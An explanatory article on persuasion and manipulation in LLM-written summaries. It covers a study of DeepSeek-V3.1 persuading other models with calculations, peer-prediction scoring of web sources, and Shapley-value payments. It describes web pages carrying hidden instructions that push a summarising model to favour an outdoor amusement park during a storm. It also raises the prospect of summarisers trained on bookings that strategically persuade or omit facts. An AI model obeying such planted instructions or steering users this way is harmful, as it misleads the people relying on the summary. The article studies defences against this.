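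The method worked well on language models, however. In 1,000 scenarios, DeepSeek-V3.1 tried to persuade models that had been told about Bayesian persuasion.

| Persuader's approach | Success when given the probabilities and payoffs | Success when it had to infer them |
|---|---|---|
| States its policy and shows the calculation | 98% | 89% |
| States its policy in everyday language | 85% | 98% |
| Uses stronger rhetoric | 38% | 74% |
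| Makes a simple appeal | 21% | 62% |

The paper's abstract attributes the gains to genuine Bayesian reasoning, but another of its experiments casts doubt on this. He and colleagues replaced the correct calculation with a wrong one, or with one that looked the same but was irrelevant to the decision. Among models with knowledge of Bayesian persuasion, the correct calculation succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the irrelevant one 75 and the wrong one 56. For other models, the figures were 55, 47 and 26 per cent.

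The persuaded models therefore noticed some errors, but irrelevant arithmetic swayed them almost as often as relevant arithmetic did. With 100 scenarios in each condition, the gaps of 5 and 8 points could be due to chance. In discussing this test, the paper attributes the larger part of the effect to the authority of the format.

A rational chooser should also become harder to persuade as the loss from a bad outcome grows. When He and colleagues tripled the loss, the success rate with the explicit calculation fell from 96 to 31 per cent, but with the everyday version it fell only from 58 to 50 per cent. They suggest that ordinary language leads to larger changes in belief. Stakes that were not spelled out may also have had less influence on the persuaded models.

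The human evidence is thin here too. It comes from 25 AI researchers who compared the messages in pairs but had no decision of their own to make. They preferred messages with a stated policy 63 per cent of the time and liked the everyday version best, while the language models used as judges tended to favour the version with the calculation.

### Authors who write to be included

A summary of many web pages also depends on the people who wrote them. A misleading page takes up only one place in a list of search results, but it can affect the whole of a summary, for example through hidden instructions for the language model to favour it. In an example from *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025), someone asks what to do in Paris during a dangerous storm. Three pages advise staying indoors, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions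 of this kind.

Their remedy is to make inclusion depend on how well a page agrees with the others. Each author decides whether to check the facts, at some cost, and what to write. She gains if the summary includes her page. The system judges each page as follows:

1. It drafts a summary from the other pages only and splits it into single claims, so an author can't choose the claims on which she is judged.
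2. A language model records whether each page supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
3. The system scores the page by comparing its positions with those of the other pages.
4. It drops the pages with low scores and writes the final summary from the rest.

The scoring rule is a form of *peer prediction*, a way of rewarding honest reports when nobody knows the correct answers. Let rᵢₖ be page i's position on claim k, and let S be 1 if two pages both support or both contradict the claims in question, and 0 otherwise. For claim k and another page j, page i scores

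S(rᵢₖ, rⱼₖ) − S(rᵢₗ, rⱼₘ),

where k, l and m are three different claims. The first term rewards agreement on the same claim. The second subtracts the agreement one would expect between positions on unrelated claims. The system averages the result over all claims and all other pages.

Suppose that half of the claims are true and that two carefully written pages are each right about 90 per cent of them. Their positions match 82 per cent of the time on the same claim and 50 per cent of the time on unrelated claims, so each page scores the difference, 0.32, on average. If one author reverses a quarter of her positions, her page is right only 70 per cent of the time and its average score falls to 0.16. A page that supports every claim matches the other page half of the time in both comparisons, so it scores zero.

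In general, if a share π of the claims is true, the expected score against page j is

2π(1 − π) αᵢ αⱼ ηᵢ ηⱼ.

Here α is the share of claims on which a page takes a position, and η is its chance of supporting a true claim minus its chance of supporting a false one. If an author has checked the facts, misreporting them can only lower her η. Truthful reporting therefore gives her the highest expected score, as long as the other pages are informative on average. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims and a suitable cut-off, checking the facts and reporting them truthfully does at least as well as any other strategy and strictly better than writing without checking.

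With an expected score of 0.32 and the paper's cut-off of 0.06, a careful page needs about 200 claims before the paper's bound guarantees it a 95 per cent chance of inclusion. The bound is cautious, so a page may need far fewer claims in practice.

The tests used 1,100 questions from Natural Questions and 1,299 from ClashEval, both standard question sets. For each question, a language model wrote seven sources. Four were reliable, one was correct but very brief, one gave a plausible false answer and one contained hidden instructions.

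| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary of claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Summary after removing low-scoring sources | 72.3% | 77.1% |

Jiang and colleagues also added four sources that contradicted every claim. A majority vote rewarded these sources for agreeing with each other, but the new rule gave them scores near zero. A truthful source's score fell steadily as it reversed more of its positions. No author in these tests rewrote a page to raise its score, so the prediction that authors would become more honest rests on the theory.

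The method also cannot protect a reader when most pages are wrong in the same way. If ten old pages call a hotel quiet and one new page reports building work, nothing in the scoring rule favours the new one. Copied pages make this worse because they repeat a claim without adding evidence. Jiang and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates first.

The rule hardly penalises omission. The model assumes that an author has no strategic reason for staying silent on a claim. But if a hotel's own website is accurate on 19 claims out of 20 and doesn't mention the builders, its expected score falls only from 0.32 to 0.304, far above the cut-off. A denial would lower the score more, since it would disagree with the pages that report the work. The rule therefore gives the hotel a reason to stay silent rather than lie, and the traveller will learn about the builders only if some other page mentions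 them.

People also need a reason to write the other pages. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) propose paying each source according to what it adds to the summary. The Shapley value averages this contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. If two reviews contain the same useful information and a third contains none, the first two share the value equally. Valuing each review by what the summary loses without it would wrongly make both worthless, because the other review still supplies the information.

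Calculating Shapley values exactly for eight reviews requires 255 summaries, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan group similar reviews and treat each group as one source. They tested the method on Amazon reviews of 24 products. Equal payments differed from the Shapley values by more than 150 per cent on average, and payments based on relevance differed by more than 30 per cent.

Such payments could reward the one guest who reports the builders, but only if the platform measures value by how useful the summary is to readers. The method accepts any measure of value, so a site could use bookings instead. Her review would then reduce the total, and her payment would be negative.

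### Which results survive

| Assumption | What the evidence shows | Which results survive |
|---|---|---|
| Every stated fact is true | Free text often contains errors; in 2025, 12 of 40 answers did | All the results for truthful summaries, if software copies facts from a correct record; with free text, a site could exploit errors by choosing among drafts |
| Omissions follow the system's policy | Models also drop material by accident | Unravelling becomes weaker; a list of required facts still protects the traveller, though she misses some good hotels |
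| Wording has no effect | A slogan can change what people expect before they see any facts | The result that a sophisticated chooser can't lose from persuasion holds only if the slogan leaves her prior accurate; lists of required facts still work if she follows them strictly |
| The system selects to serve a goal | Models can learn to persuade other models, but these tests didn't make them choose from a fixed record | Results for strategic systems are a sensible warning about summarisers trained on bookings, not a proven description of them |
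| The chooser can rely on the stated policy | A persuader can state any policy, and models accept irrelevant calculations almost as readily as correct ones | Results that need commitment hold only if something outside the conversation enforces the policy |
| The record is given | Authors can write to influence the summary; scoring them against each other removed many false claims in tests | Truthfulness is achievable if most sources are informative and independent; completeness is not guaranteed |
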